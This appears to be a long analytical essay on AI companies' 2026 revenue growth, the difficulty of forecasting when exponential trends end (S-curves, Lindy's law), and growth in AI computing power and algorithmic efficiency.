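| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | OpenAI revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Combined ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter |
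|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 132% | 5.7 | – | 10.4 | – |
| Second | 11.6 | 144% | 6.7 | 18% | 18.3 | 75% |
| Third | 17.0 | 47% | 10.0 | nearly 50% | 27.0 | 48% |

Anthropic's growth rates come from *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026), and OpenAI's first-quarter revenue comes from the research firm Sacra. At its first-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would have grown 29-fold in a year. The second-quarter rate compounds to 35-fold, which would have meant about $400 billion a quarter by mid-2027, so a slowdown was certain. The extrapolation depends on where growth settles, and 47 percent a quarter still compounds to about 4.7-fold a year. The combined rate of 48 percent compounds to almost the same, which matches the pace of 2025. On these numbers alone, growth jumped temporarily in the spring of 2026 and has since returned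 to its earlier trend.

Other details suggest a sharper slowdown. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter but by only $5.4 billion in the third. Under exponential growth, each increase should be larger than the last, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. You and Bye had noticed signs of slowing before these results came out. By their rough figures, combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of the year and then took about four months to double again.

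Quarterly revenue also lags a slowdown because it averages over three months. If OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, its revenue for the quarter will be $12.5 billion, up 25 percent from the third, even though sales will not have grown between October and December. Part of Anthropic's 47 percent likewise reflects growth in the spring.

Run rates are more up to date. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by adding 13 times its usage fees from the past 28 days to 12 times its monthly subscription fees. The run rate was about $71 billion on September 30 and $81 billion on October 31. If revenue had grown steadily by 47 percent a quarter, the September figure would have been about $77 billion, so growth was probably weaker in late summer than the quarterly result suggests.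 Press reports had put the run rate at $65 billion in July, which would mean it rose only 9 percent over August and September combined, equivalent to 1.7-fold a year. The 14 percent rise in October is equivalent to almost fivefold a year. A single strong or weak month can change the annualized rate that much, and holidays also affect usage, according to the filing.

OpenAI's latest figures are weaker. Its chief financial officer had told investors that the run rate grew 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September, and in October the company forecast at least $70 billion by the end of the year. But at the end of November the run rate was still roughly $50 billion, about 20 percent below internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The run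 rate would have to grow by 40 percent in December to meet the October forecast. The report attributes the weakness partly to a poor reception for OpenAI's new model. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that existing customers had not increased their spending.

Anthropic's October figure and OpenAI's November figure add up to $131 billion, 25 percent more than You and Bye's August total. That increase took three to three and a half months, depending on the dates compared, which is a rate of 2.1- to 2.4-fold a year. The most recent data therefore fit the "doubles every year" row better than the "triples" row. But three months is a short period, and OpenAI's growth had been just as slow in the second quarter before it jumped in the third. The total also leaves out customers who switch to other suppliers. Forlini notes that Google's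 newest model was gaining market share in late November, so spending on AI as a whole may have grown faster than these two companies' sales.

Growth has probably slowed from the extraordinary pace of early 2026 to between two- and fivefold a year. The full-year figures will not show this slowdown. Even if neither company grows in December, their combined run rate will have risen more than fourfold in 2026, about as much as in 2025.

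Anthropic expects slower growth, writing in its prospectus, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates." Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to warn investors about every possible risk, so the warning alone is weak evidence. The reasons it gives are more informative: early adoption, the newness of the market and rapid initial expansion among customers, all of which fade with time. According to Ehsan, the number of customers that pay Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. That is about a 12.5-fold increase, almost exactly as fast as revenue grew in that time. To keep up that pace for two more years, Anthropic would need 1.9 million such customers. Well before then, most growth would have to come from existing customers spending more, and OpenAI's customers had just stopped increasing their spending.

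These figures support the floor claim. If both companies' sales stay at their latest run rates through December, their combined revenue for 2026 will be about $88 billion. A full year at those rates would bring in $131 billion, almost 50 percent more. Their share of GDP would be lower in 2027 than in 2026 only if sales dropped by nearly 30 percent at the start of 2027 and stayed there, so a plateau like OpenAI's would not lower it.

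### How fast large companies have grown before

Companies have rarely kept up such growth once they were large. In October 2025, Epoch AI looked for precedents for OpenAI's plan to increase its revenue from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028, and found none. Seven US companies in the past fifty years had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in a decade or less. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years. Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Their median growth rate over those years was about 30 percent a year. Outside the United States, TikTok's owner ByteDance took five years. The search relied heavily on language models with spot checks by hand, so it may have missed cases.

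Very few companies with more than $10 billion in revenue have doubled it in a year. Nvidia did so twice in a row, starting from about $28 billion, because of demand for AI chips. The drug maker Gilead went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 after introducing a new hepatitis C treatment, and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices spiked. Revenue at both Gilead and Cheniere leveled off and declined over the next two years. Each depended on a single source of demand, which is a reason to ask how much AI revenue depends on programming.

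The fastest-growing companies have taken less and less time to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Microsoft needed 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance 6. Part of the speedup comes from measuring in dollars, since $100 billion is a smaller share of the economy than it was a generation ago.

Epoch AI found only four US companies whose revenue had grown from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion in three years, and Anthropic did it in two. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. It then reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*. A fourth quarter at October's run rate would bring the year to about $53 billion. OpenAI is also ahead of the plan that Epoch AI considered unlikely, which required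 revenue to grow 2.3-fold in 2026. Even with a flat fourth quarter, OpenAI's 2026 revenue would be about $35 billion, or 2.7 times the $13 billion it expected for 2025.

So precedent was a poor guide to 2026, but continued doubling will be harder. If Anthropic doubles its revenue in 2027, it will have matched Nvidia, whose second doubling started from about $60 billion. Doubling again in 2028, from more than $100 billion, would be a first among the companies Epoch AI found. The "doubles every year" row in the table requires more than three years of doubling in a row, so it is a less cautious assumption than it looks. Precedents for single companies are somewhat too strict here, because an industry can also grow through new entrants.

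OpenAI itself expects its revenue growth to slow sharply. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the company projected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. Reaching that from about $35 billion in 2026 requires growth of roughly 70 percent a year. Tripling every year would give $2.8 trillion, ten times as much. The projection predates most of the growth in 2026, so OpenAI may have raised it since. Still, it is far below the trend, even though OpenAI needs to raise money and so has reason to present an optimistic forecast.

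### Extending the growth to an absurd result

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, from $41 million to $4.6 billion. At that rate, it would reach $4.6 quadrillion in 2031, about 40 times the size of today's world economy. World GDP would have to grow by 86 percent a year to match that. Skeptics use calculations like this to argue that the growth rate is no guide to the long run, since any company that grows faster than the economy would eventually overtake it if both growth rates continued. A restaurant chain with $4 billion in sales and growth of 15 percent a year would pass today's world GDP in about 73 years, and nobody takes this as evidence that restaurants will transform the economy.

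The objection is correct that growth has to stop, but it doesn't establish when. The restaurant chain could keep growing at its usual rate for decades before its sales reached even 1 percent of world GDP. By contrast, two more years of tripling from August's level would bring OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue to $945 billion, almost 1 percent of world GDP, even if it never grew again. A third year would bring it to $2.8 trillion. Someone can accept that six more years of such growth are impossible and still think that two are likely. Two would be enough for AI's share of the economy to multiply quickly, which is the steep-rise claim.

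This reply shows that the trend doesn't have to last long to matter, but not that it will last long enough. To judge that, we need to know what is driving it. The same revenue could come from AI that is very useful for a limited set of jobs, such as programming, where demand will run out. It could come partly from customers who are spending investors' money during a boom. Or it could come from models that keep improving and become useful for one kind of work after another. Total revenue looks much the same in all three cases until growth slows. Supply could also limit growth if chip factories or investors can't keep up. And growth might speed up again if AI became able to take over whole jobs, so extending the trend could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

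Forecasting AI's effect on the economy also requires an uncertain estimate of how much extra output each dollar of revenue produces. Suppose half of the latest $131 billion in revenue comes from American customers and each dollar they pay produces ten dollars of additional GDP. If revenue triples every year, AI would account for 20 percent of US GDP, or about $6.2 trillion, in two years. If each dollar produces only three dollars of GDP, reaching that share would take just over three years.

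Unless the productivity statistics are missing a great deal, each dollar of AI revenue has so far come with far less than ten dollars of extra output. The two companies' annualized revenue averaged about $73 billion in the second quarter of 2026. With a multiplier of ten and the same other assumptions, AI would already have been adding about $365 billion to the US economy, or 1.2 percent of GDP, but Carollo and colleagues found little detectable effect on productivity by then. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that users gain about ten times what they pay, but this counts consumer surplus (the value of a product to its users beyond its price), which GDP mostly leaves out.

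## When it is reasonable to expect a trend to continue

Several years of fast growth give some reason to expect more, but they are very little help in predicting where the growth will end. Forecasters have often predicted a slowdown too soon, and sometimes they have missed one that was close. Someone who knows only how long a trend has lasted can still roughly estimate the odds that it will continue, though the estimate depends heavily on which starting date they choose.

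### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Exponential growth follows the formula

y(t) = y₀ × e^(kt)

where y₀ is the starting level, t is the time since then and k is the growth rate. The most common S-curve, called the logistic curve, also has a ceiling, L:

y(t) = L ÷ (1 + (L ÷ y₀ − 1) × e^(−kt))

On this curve, the quantity rises at a rate of k × y × (1 − y ÷ L). While y is small compared with L, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The factor falls to one-half when y reaches half of L. This is the inflection point, after which the curve rises more and more slowly.

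The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first triples every year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling of 10,000 | S-curve with ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 26.9 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 81 | 80 | 75 |
| 6 | 729 | 680 | 422 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 3,962 | 868 |

After three years, the three curves are still within 3 percent of one another, although one S-curve's ceiling is ten times the other's and the exponential has no ceiling. Figures for AI revenue are far less accurate than that, as the $20 billion disagreement over OpenAI's run rate showed. By year eight, the exponential is more than seven times as high as the lower S-curve.

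*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why the ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate before the inflection point. With perfect data, three measurements would be enough to work out the whole curve. But early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling, so small errors in the data produce huge errors in the estimated ceiling. Real growth also may not slow down the way the logistic formula assumes. In one of the paper's examples, growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so no data from before that point, however precise, would help to locate the ceiling.

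In a simulation of two epidemics in populations with different levels of immunity, case numbers are the same for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the early cases come mostly from one small group. New technologies can spread in a similar way. If programmers take up AI faster than other workers, we can't tell from their spending how many other workers will follow.

An S-curve fitted to early data tends to put the ceiling too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, especially when the data are noisy. The survey recommends favoring the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling tend toward twice the current level, with the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound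 unless there is reason to think that growth starts to slow very early.

### Predictions that growth was about to end

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, collects several failed predictions of this kind. Alexander is answering people who dismiss forecasts of AI progress by pointing out that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He agrees that every process runs into physical or practical limits, but sees no reason why growth should end just when someone happens to make a forecast.

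Solar power is one of Alexander's examples. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* kept projecting that new installations would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations also repeatedly projected that the decline in birth rates would soon slow, but in country after country the rate went on falling at the same pace. Alexander thinks South Korea's rate may finally have flattened in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

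Knowing that a limit exists doesn't prevent the error. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues recount that production kept rising as predictions of an imminent peak multiplied. They also describe a peer-reviewed study from July 2020 that predicted a total of about 14 million Covid-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high, partly because of later waves that the forecasts had not included. AI revenue also exceeded the early expectations of You and Bye.

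Anyone who extended the rise in the airspeed record would have made the opposite mistake. The record rose through several generations of engines. Each improved until it reached its limits, and a better one replaced it, except for the last, which reached a maximum of about 3,500 kilometers per hour. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, so the record still stands. Investors who expected Gilead or Cheniere to keep growing after their revenue doubled would also have been disappointed.

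These cases show that both errors happen, but not how often. Alexander chose most of his examples because the forecasters were wrong in the same direction. A fair count would also include correct predictions of a slowdown.

### An S-curve for AI capability

The example Alexander ranks as the worst concerns AI itself. The research group METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019.

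Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data fit a plateau just as well. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before they published the paper. If this fit is right, progress had already begun to slow by the time the paper came out.

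They also proposed an explanation. In their second model, a system's ability is its basic skill multiplied by a boost from training it to reason through problems step by step. Each part follows its own S-curve. Basic skill passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning boost was due to pass its own in June 2026. Because the parts multiply, a new technique can keep total ability growing quickly while an older one levels off. Once the last technique levels off, progress stops unless there is another breakthrough. They leave it to others to judge whether there will be one.

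Alexander reports that the next model released after the analysis landed above the team's curve. This is evidence against an immediate plateau, but it weakens the paper's case less than it might seem. Ge and colleagues wrote that they were not trying to produce a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. Their two-part model also stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so a model released before then could hardly refute it.

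The way they measured the fit is a bigger weakness. They minimized the squared error in the time horizon itself, while METR fits its logarithm. Early models had horizons of seconds or minutes, so the curve can miss them by a factor of ten with almost no effect on the total error. A handful of recent models therefore determine most of the result. The average squared error was 27 for their simple S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the two methods minimize different errors.

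A separate reanalysis supports their more modest aim. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of curve to newer METR data: a steady exponential, two curves that accelerate, and one that flattens toward a ceiling. All four fit the past data about equally well. AI reaches month-long tasks around September 2028 on the steady exponential and around November 2027 on the faster accelerating curve, but almost never reaches them on the flattening curve.

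### Lindy's law and the 22 percent figure

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. When we don't understand that process, he proposes Lindy's law as the default, which is to assume that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

He illustrates this with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other 10 minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt much sooner, because arriving in the final hour of a 100,000-year wait would be an extraordinary coincidence.

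The physicist J. Richard Gott turned this intuition into a formula. Suppose a trend is t years old and will last T years in total. If there is nothing special about the present moment, the fraction of the trend's life that has already passed, t ÷ T, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that t ÷ T is no larger than t ÷ (t + s). So:

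chance of lasting at least s more years = t ÷ (t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. Its chance of lasting at least two more years is 7 ÷ 9, or 78 percent.

| Further years | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a seven-year-old trend lasts that long | 88% | 78% | 50% | 33% | 10% |

Seven more years is the median, since the trend has an even chance of lasting longer than that. Alexander also writes that it should continue for seven more years "on average", but the mean under this formula is infinite because the chance of survival falls so slowly over time. If we cap the trend's remaining life at 100 years, the mean is 19 years. If we cap it at 1,000, the mean is 35, and each further tenfold increase in the cap adds about 16 years.

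The forecast depends on whether a trend's current age is used as its median or mean remaining life. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that using the mean requires squaring the whole fraction t ÷ (t + s), which otherwise gives the chance that a trend of age t lasts another s years. For a seven-year-old trend, this raises the chance of ending within two years from 22 to 40 percent and cuts the median remaining life from seven years to about three.

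Ord also describes a way to derive Lindy's law without assuming that we observe the trend at a random moment. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year it survives is evidence that the chance is low, so we should expect an older trend to last longer even if age hasn't made it sturdier. If every possible value was equally likely at the start, a trend that has survived seven years has a 20 percent chance of ending in the next two, close to Alexander's figure.

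### Objections to using a trend's age

Gott's argument depends on ignoring what we know about how long things of a given kind usually last. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, agrees that at any moment about half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but points out that a ten-year-old dog doesn't therefore have an even chance of reaching twenty. In 1999 Caves, a physicist, listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six older than ten. For each one, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

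Caves concludes that Gott's rule is reasonable only when nobody can identify a natural time scale. AI growth has several, such as the time it takes to build a power plant or pay off a loan for chips. But it is harder to use these to estimate how long the growth will last than it is to estimate a dog's lifespan, because there have been millions of dogs and only one AI boom.

The rule also did well when Gott applied it to the 44 plays running in New York on a single day in 1993. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within Gott's 95 percent confidence ranges. But these ranges were very wide. For a play that had been running for a year, the rule predicts between nine more days and 39 more years. Ord shows that half of all Lindy estimates will be too high and half too low whatever the true pattern of lifespans, but for things such as human lives they are often badly wrong in both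 directions.

Lindy's law also fails if the risk of ending rises exponentially with age, as it does for older people. This could apply to AI, because a quantity that triples every year grows more in the next year than in its whole history, and may go from a small fraction of a fixed limit to most of it within two or three years. The law works better if the limit keeps rising, for example because chip factories expand or AI becomes useful for new kinds of work.

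The choice of starting date causes more trouble in practice. Applied to AI revenue, the same formula gives very different answers:

| Start of the trend | Age (years) | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of growth from coding agents, late 2025 | 1 | 67% |
| You and Bye's combined revenue figures, start of 2024 | 3 | 40% |
| Launch of ChatGPT, late 2022 | 4 | 33% |
| Alexander's date for the current era of AI, 2019 | 7 | 22% |

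Applied to the steep-rise claim, these odds give a three-year-old trend a 59 percent chance of lasting another 2.1 years, the time revenue that triples each year would need to reach 1 percent of today's world GDP. The chance of lasting the 4.2 years needed to reach 10 percent is 42 percent. For a seven-year-old trend, the chances are 77 and 63 percent. But Alexander's seven years refer to improvements in capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no revenue in 2019, so the figures for a three-year-old trend fit sales better.

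Even the earlier odds assume that tripling is still under way, although growth in the autumn of 2026 was closer to doubling. If that was the start of a new trend, about three months old, Lindy's law gives it only an 11 percent chance of lasting two more years. If it was a brief fluctuation in the old trend, the earlier odds still apply. Lindy's law can't show which description is right. It also doesn't predict whether growth will speed up or slow down when a trend ends.

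The forecast also depends on the choice of comparison. On Epoch AI's list of very large companies, only Nvidia doubled its revenue twice in a row, which suggests that continued doubling is unlikely. But semiconductors improved rapidly for decades. Lindy's law is meant for cases with no obvious comparison, whereas AI has many, and they support different forecasts.

Another objection is that people notice trends because they have lasted. If 1,000 companies each have a 50 percent chance of doubling their sales in any given year, about eight will double their sales every year for seven years, and investors will talk about those eight. Lindy's law would give each of them an 88 percent chance of doubling again, but the true chance is still 50 percent.

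In Ord's analysis, if some companies have better prospects than others, the survivors will mostly be those companies, so a long streak is evidence of more growth to come. The objection is decisive only if we know that every company has the same chance. Some of AI's growth may be luck, but it seems unlikely that a thousand other industries had an equal chance of growing as fast.

Extending the trend doesn't work for stock prices. If it did, investors could get rich by buying the shares that had risen most over the past three years and holding them for three more. Recent winners do sometimes keep rising for a while, but not reliably enough for that. When investors expect a stock to rise, they buy it at once, which pushes up the price until the expected gain is gone. Customers' spending on AI has no such mechanism. A company's revenue can grow for years along a path that everyone foresaw, while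 its share price barely moves because investors had already paid for that growth.

### The demand for a causal explanation

The physicist David Deutsch raises a more general objection in *A new way to explain explanation* (2009). He argues that science progresses by seeking explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing any detail would spoil them. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter, but another god or motive would have served equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because every detail is needed. It also accounts for the height of the sun at different times of year and the opposite seasons in the two hemispheres. If someone predicts that a trend will continue without an explanation of this kind, Deutsch says, "you're being told a wizard did it."

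Revenue growth alone doesn't prove that AI will transform the economy. The explanation "AI is improving, so revenue will keep rising" can be adjusted to fit whatever happens. If growth slowed, a supporter could say that businesses needed time to adapt, and if it sped up, that they had finished adapting. A useful explanation would rule out some outcomes. For instance, it might imply that AI companies' revenue from lawyers and accountants should rise soon after models become reliable at their work.

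But Deutsch's demand applies equally to people who predict a slowdown, because "every exponential ends" is no more a causal explanation than "the trend will continue". Alexander similarly argues that someone who claims AI will never reach a certain level should either present a model of how progress works, with estimates for things like data center growth, or explain why their default isn't Lindy's law. People who predict a steep rise should meet the same standard. Lindy's law provides odds for people who have to decide before anyone has a good explanation, but those odds are too uncertain to support a confident forecast in either direction.

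Knowing what drives a trend can help a forecaster predict when it will end, as epidemics show. In a simple model where people mix at random, an infection stops spreading once a fraction 1 − 1 ÷ R of the population has become immune, where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 3, the threshold is two-thirds. A forecaster can calculate this while cases are still growing exponentially, but could not find it by fitting a curve to the case counts. The calculation depends on the estimate of R, which is poor early in a new epidemic. If R is really 2, the threshold is one-half.

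Partial knowledge of a trend can also help. In a simulation, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from the early part of an S-curve whose true ceiling was 1. When they estimated the growth rate from the same data, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 over 500 trials. When they knew the growth rate in advance, it averaged 1.04. Any single estimate was still far less certain than either average.

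For AI, some of the causes are easier to study than the overall trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), identifies three that are useful for prediction. Growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, investment reflects the judgment of people with money at stake, and scaling laws describe how performance has improved with the resources developers put into training. The review warns that few forecasts have come due, so nobody knows how accurate these methods are. Still, a forecaster can check whether chip orders and planned power plants are large enough for two more years of growth and consider the following five years separately, whereas Lindy's law treats both periods the same way.

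The floor claim depends on causes even more than the steep-rise claim does, because it concerns what happens after growth ends. The airspeed record stayed where it was after it stopped rising, since a record can't fall. Gilead's revenue dropped after its peak, partly because its drug cured patients, who no longer had to buy it. Customers pay AI companies again every month, so a plateau is more likely than a collapse as long as they find the product worth the price.

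## Growth in computing power, and the physical limits on it

Computing power is the easiest cause of AI's growth to measure, because a few companies make nearly all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Shortages of memory and electricity could slow this growth further, but no physical limit looks likely to stop it before about 2028.

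### What the different growth rates measure

Published growth rates for AI computing range from about 2.5-fold to fivefold a year, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's estimates include these:

| Quantity | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold so far | 2.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
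| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |

The two figures for the year to mid-2026 come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of findings. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, and Epoch AI puts its growth at four- to sixfold. Epoch AI measures chip capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many calculations per second. The H100 was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

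The recent drop in the growth of total capacity is mostly a delayed effect of the earlier slowdown in the growth of chip sales, not evidence of a new one. Suppose that chip sales had always grown sixfold a year and then switched to 2.5-fold at the start of 2024. The total would grow 3.9-fold in 2024, 2.9-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026, getting closer to 2.5-fold each year. The actual figures are similar. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, before the 2.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026.

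### More money and better chips

The computing power that companies buy equals the money they spend multiplied by the performance they get per dollar. Epoch AI publishes both for each quarter from 2023 to 2025, and adding up the quarters gives yearly totals:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Spending multiplied by | Performance per dollar multiplied by | Computing power multiplied by |
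|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1 | 1.23 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.63 | 1.91 | 3.1 |

In 2024 most of the growth came from buyers spending three times as much. In 2025 spending rose by only 63 percent, but a dollar bought almost twice as much computing because Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. (Counted in H100-equivalents, the growth in 2025 was 2.7-fold. The difference probably arises because that unit ignores how fast the newest chips handle 4-bit numbers.)

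Over the three years, performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It rises in spurts as new generations of chips arrive. As of July 2026, Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations.

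### Why training compute grew faster

The largest training runs grew faster than chip sales because developers built bigger clusters of chips and also ran them for longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives figures for each factor. The cost of the chips in the largest clusters rose 1.9-fold a year, and performance per dollar rose 1.3-fold. The power that training runs drew grew 2.1-fold a year and the energy they used grew about threefold, so their length must have grown about 1.4-fold. Multiplying these gives:

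1.9 (cost of the cluster) × 1.3 (performance per dollar) × 1.4 (length of run) ≈ 3.5

The report puts the actual growth of training compute at four- to fivefold a year. Less precise arithmetic probably explains part of the remaining gap. A chip works roughly twice as fast when developers halve the number of bits in each number, and they have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that little or no room remains for further cuts.

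The report also says that the cost of a training run rose about 2.5-fold a year. Each run is charged only for the time it uses the chips, so this growth rate already includes the growth in run length. Multiplying the two rates would count the growth in length twice.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. In a simple model, a developer has to finish by a fixed date and can't upgrade partway through. If the developer's computing power, counting better algorithms, grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount proportional to

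L × e^(−gL)

This is highest when L = 1 ÷ g. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, g is 2.3 and the best length is about five months. If it grows fourfold, the best length is almost nine months. Sevilla and Edelman, two Epoch AI researchers, reached a similar range of three to six months in a 2025 podcast. They added that stopping there also leaves developers the time they need to turn a trained model into a product. *AI in 2030* cites signs that the largest runs had already settled at around two months.

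### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer calculations. Researchers combine this with growth in hardware by measuring effective compute, the number of calculations that older algorithms would have needed for the same result. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors:

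1.5 (performance per dollar) × 2.5 (money spent) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year. The first two factors give 3.75, close to the measured growth in training compute, and the third factor is the least certain.

One estimate of the third factor comes from the prices of running models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked what it cost between April 2024 and late 2025 to reach a given score on several tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the models that offered the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that decline came from competition, which squeezed profit margins. To remove this effect, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the cost of the computing. Dividing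 by the fall in hardware prices then left a gain of about threefold a year from algorithms.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this estimate a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold. The average also combines very different rates. Among all models, prices fell 31-fold a year at the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7-fold at the lowest.

Those prices measure efficiency in running models, and the gains in training could differ. An earlier analysis of 231 language models found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates range from no gain to 50-fold, depending on which family of models the researchers used to separate the effects of algorithms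 from those of scale.

More fundamentally, the factors may not be independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and others measured the effects of individual inventions and found that most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as models get larger. One of these, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Of a total gain of 6,930-fold, only about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale. If they are right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms results from more computing and would fade if computing stopped growing.

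Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts algorithmic progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size are held fixed. Using this figure instead of 3 would cut the growth of effective compute from about elevenfold a year to sixfold. Genewein and colleagues describe the history differently, as many small improvements that add up. But even on their account, it would be risky to assume that algorithms will keep improving threefold a year after hardware growth slows.

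### Why capacity for agents has grown fastest

Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power, largely because newer chips improved in memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They have to keep track of a lot of text, which puts unusual demands on memory.

A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, and this stage is limited by how fast the chips can calculate. It then produces its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips must fetch the entire model from memory again, along with a stored record of the text so far, so the limit at this stage is usually memory bandwidth, or how fast data can move between memory and processor.

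Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The rack reads the 500-gigabyte model in 0.87 milliseconds. One reading serves every user whose request the rack is handling at that moment, but the rack has to read each user's record separately. With about 8,500 tokens per user, reading the records takes as long as reading the model when there are about 1,800 users. With 128,000 tokens per user, which is typical of some agent work, the two times are equal at about 120 users.

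Long tasks use far more capacity. Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens per request, they could produce only 500 million a second.

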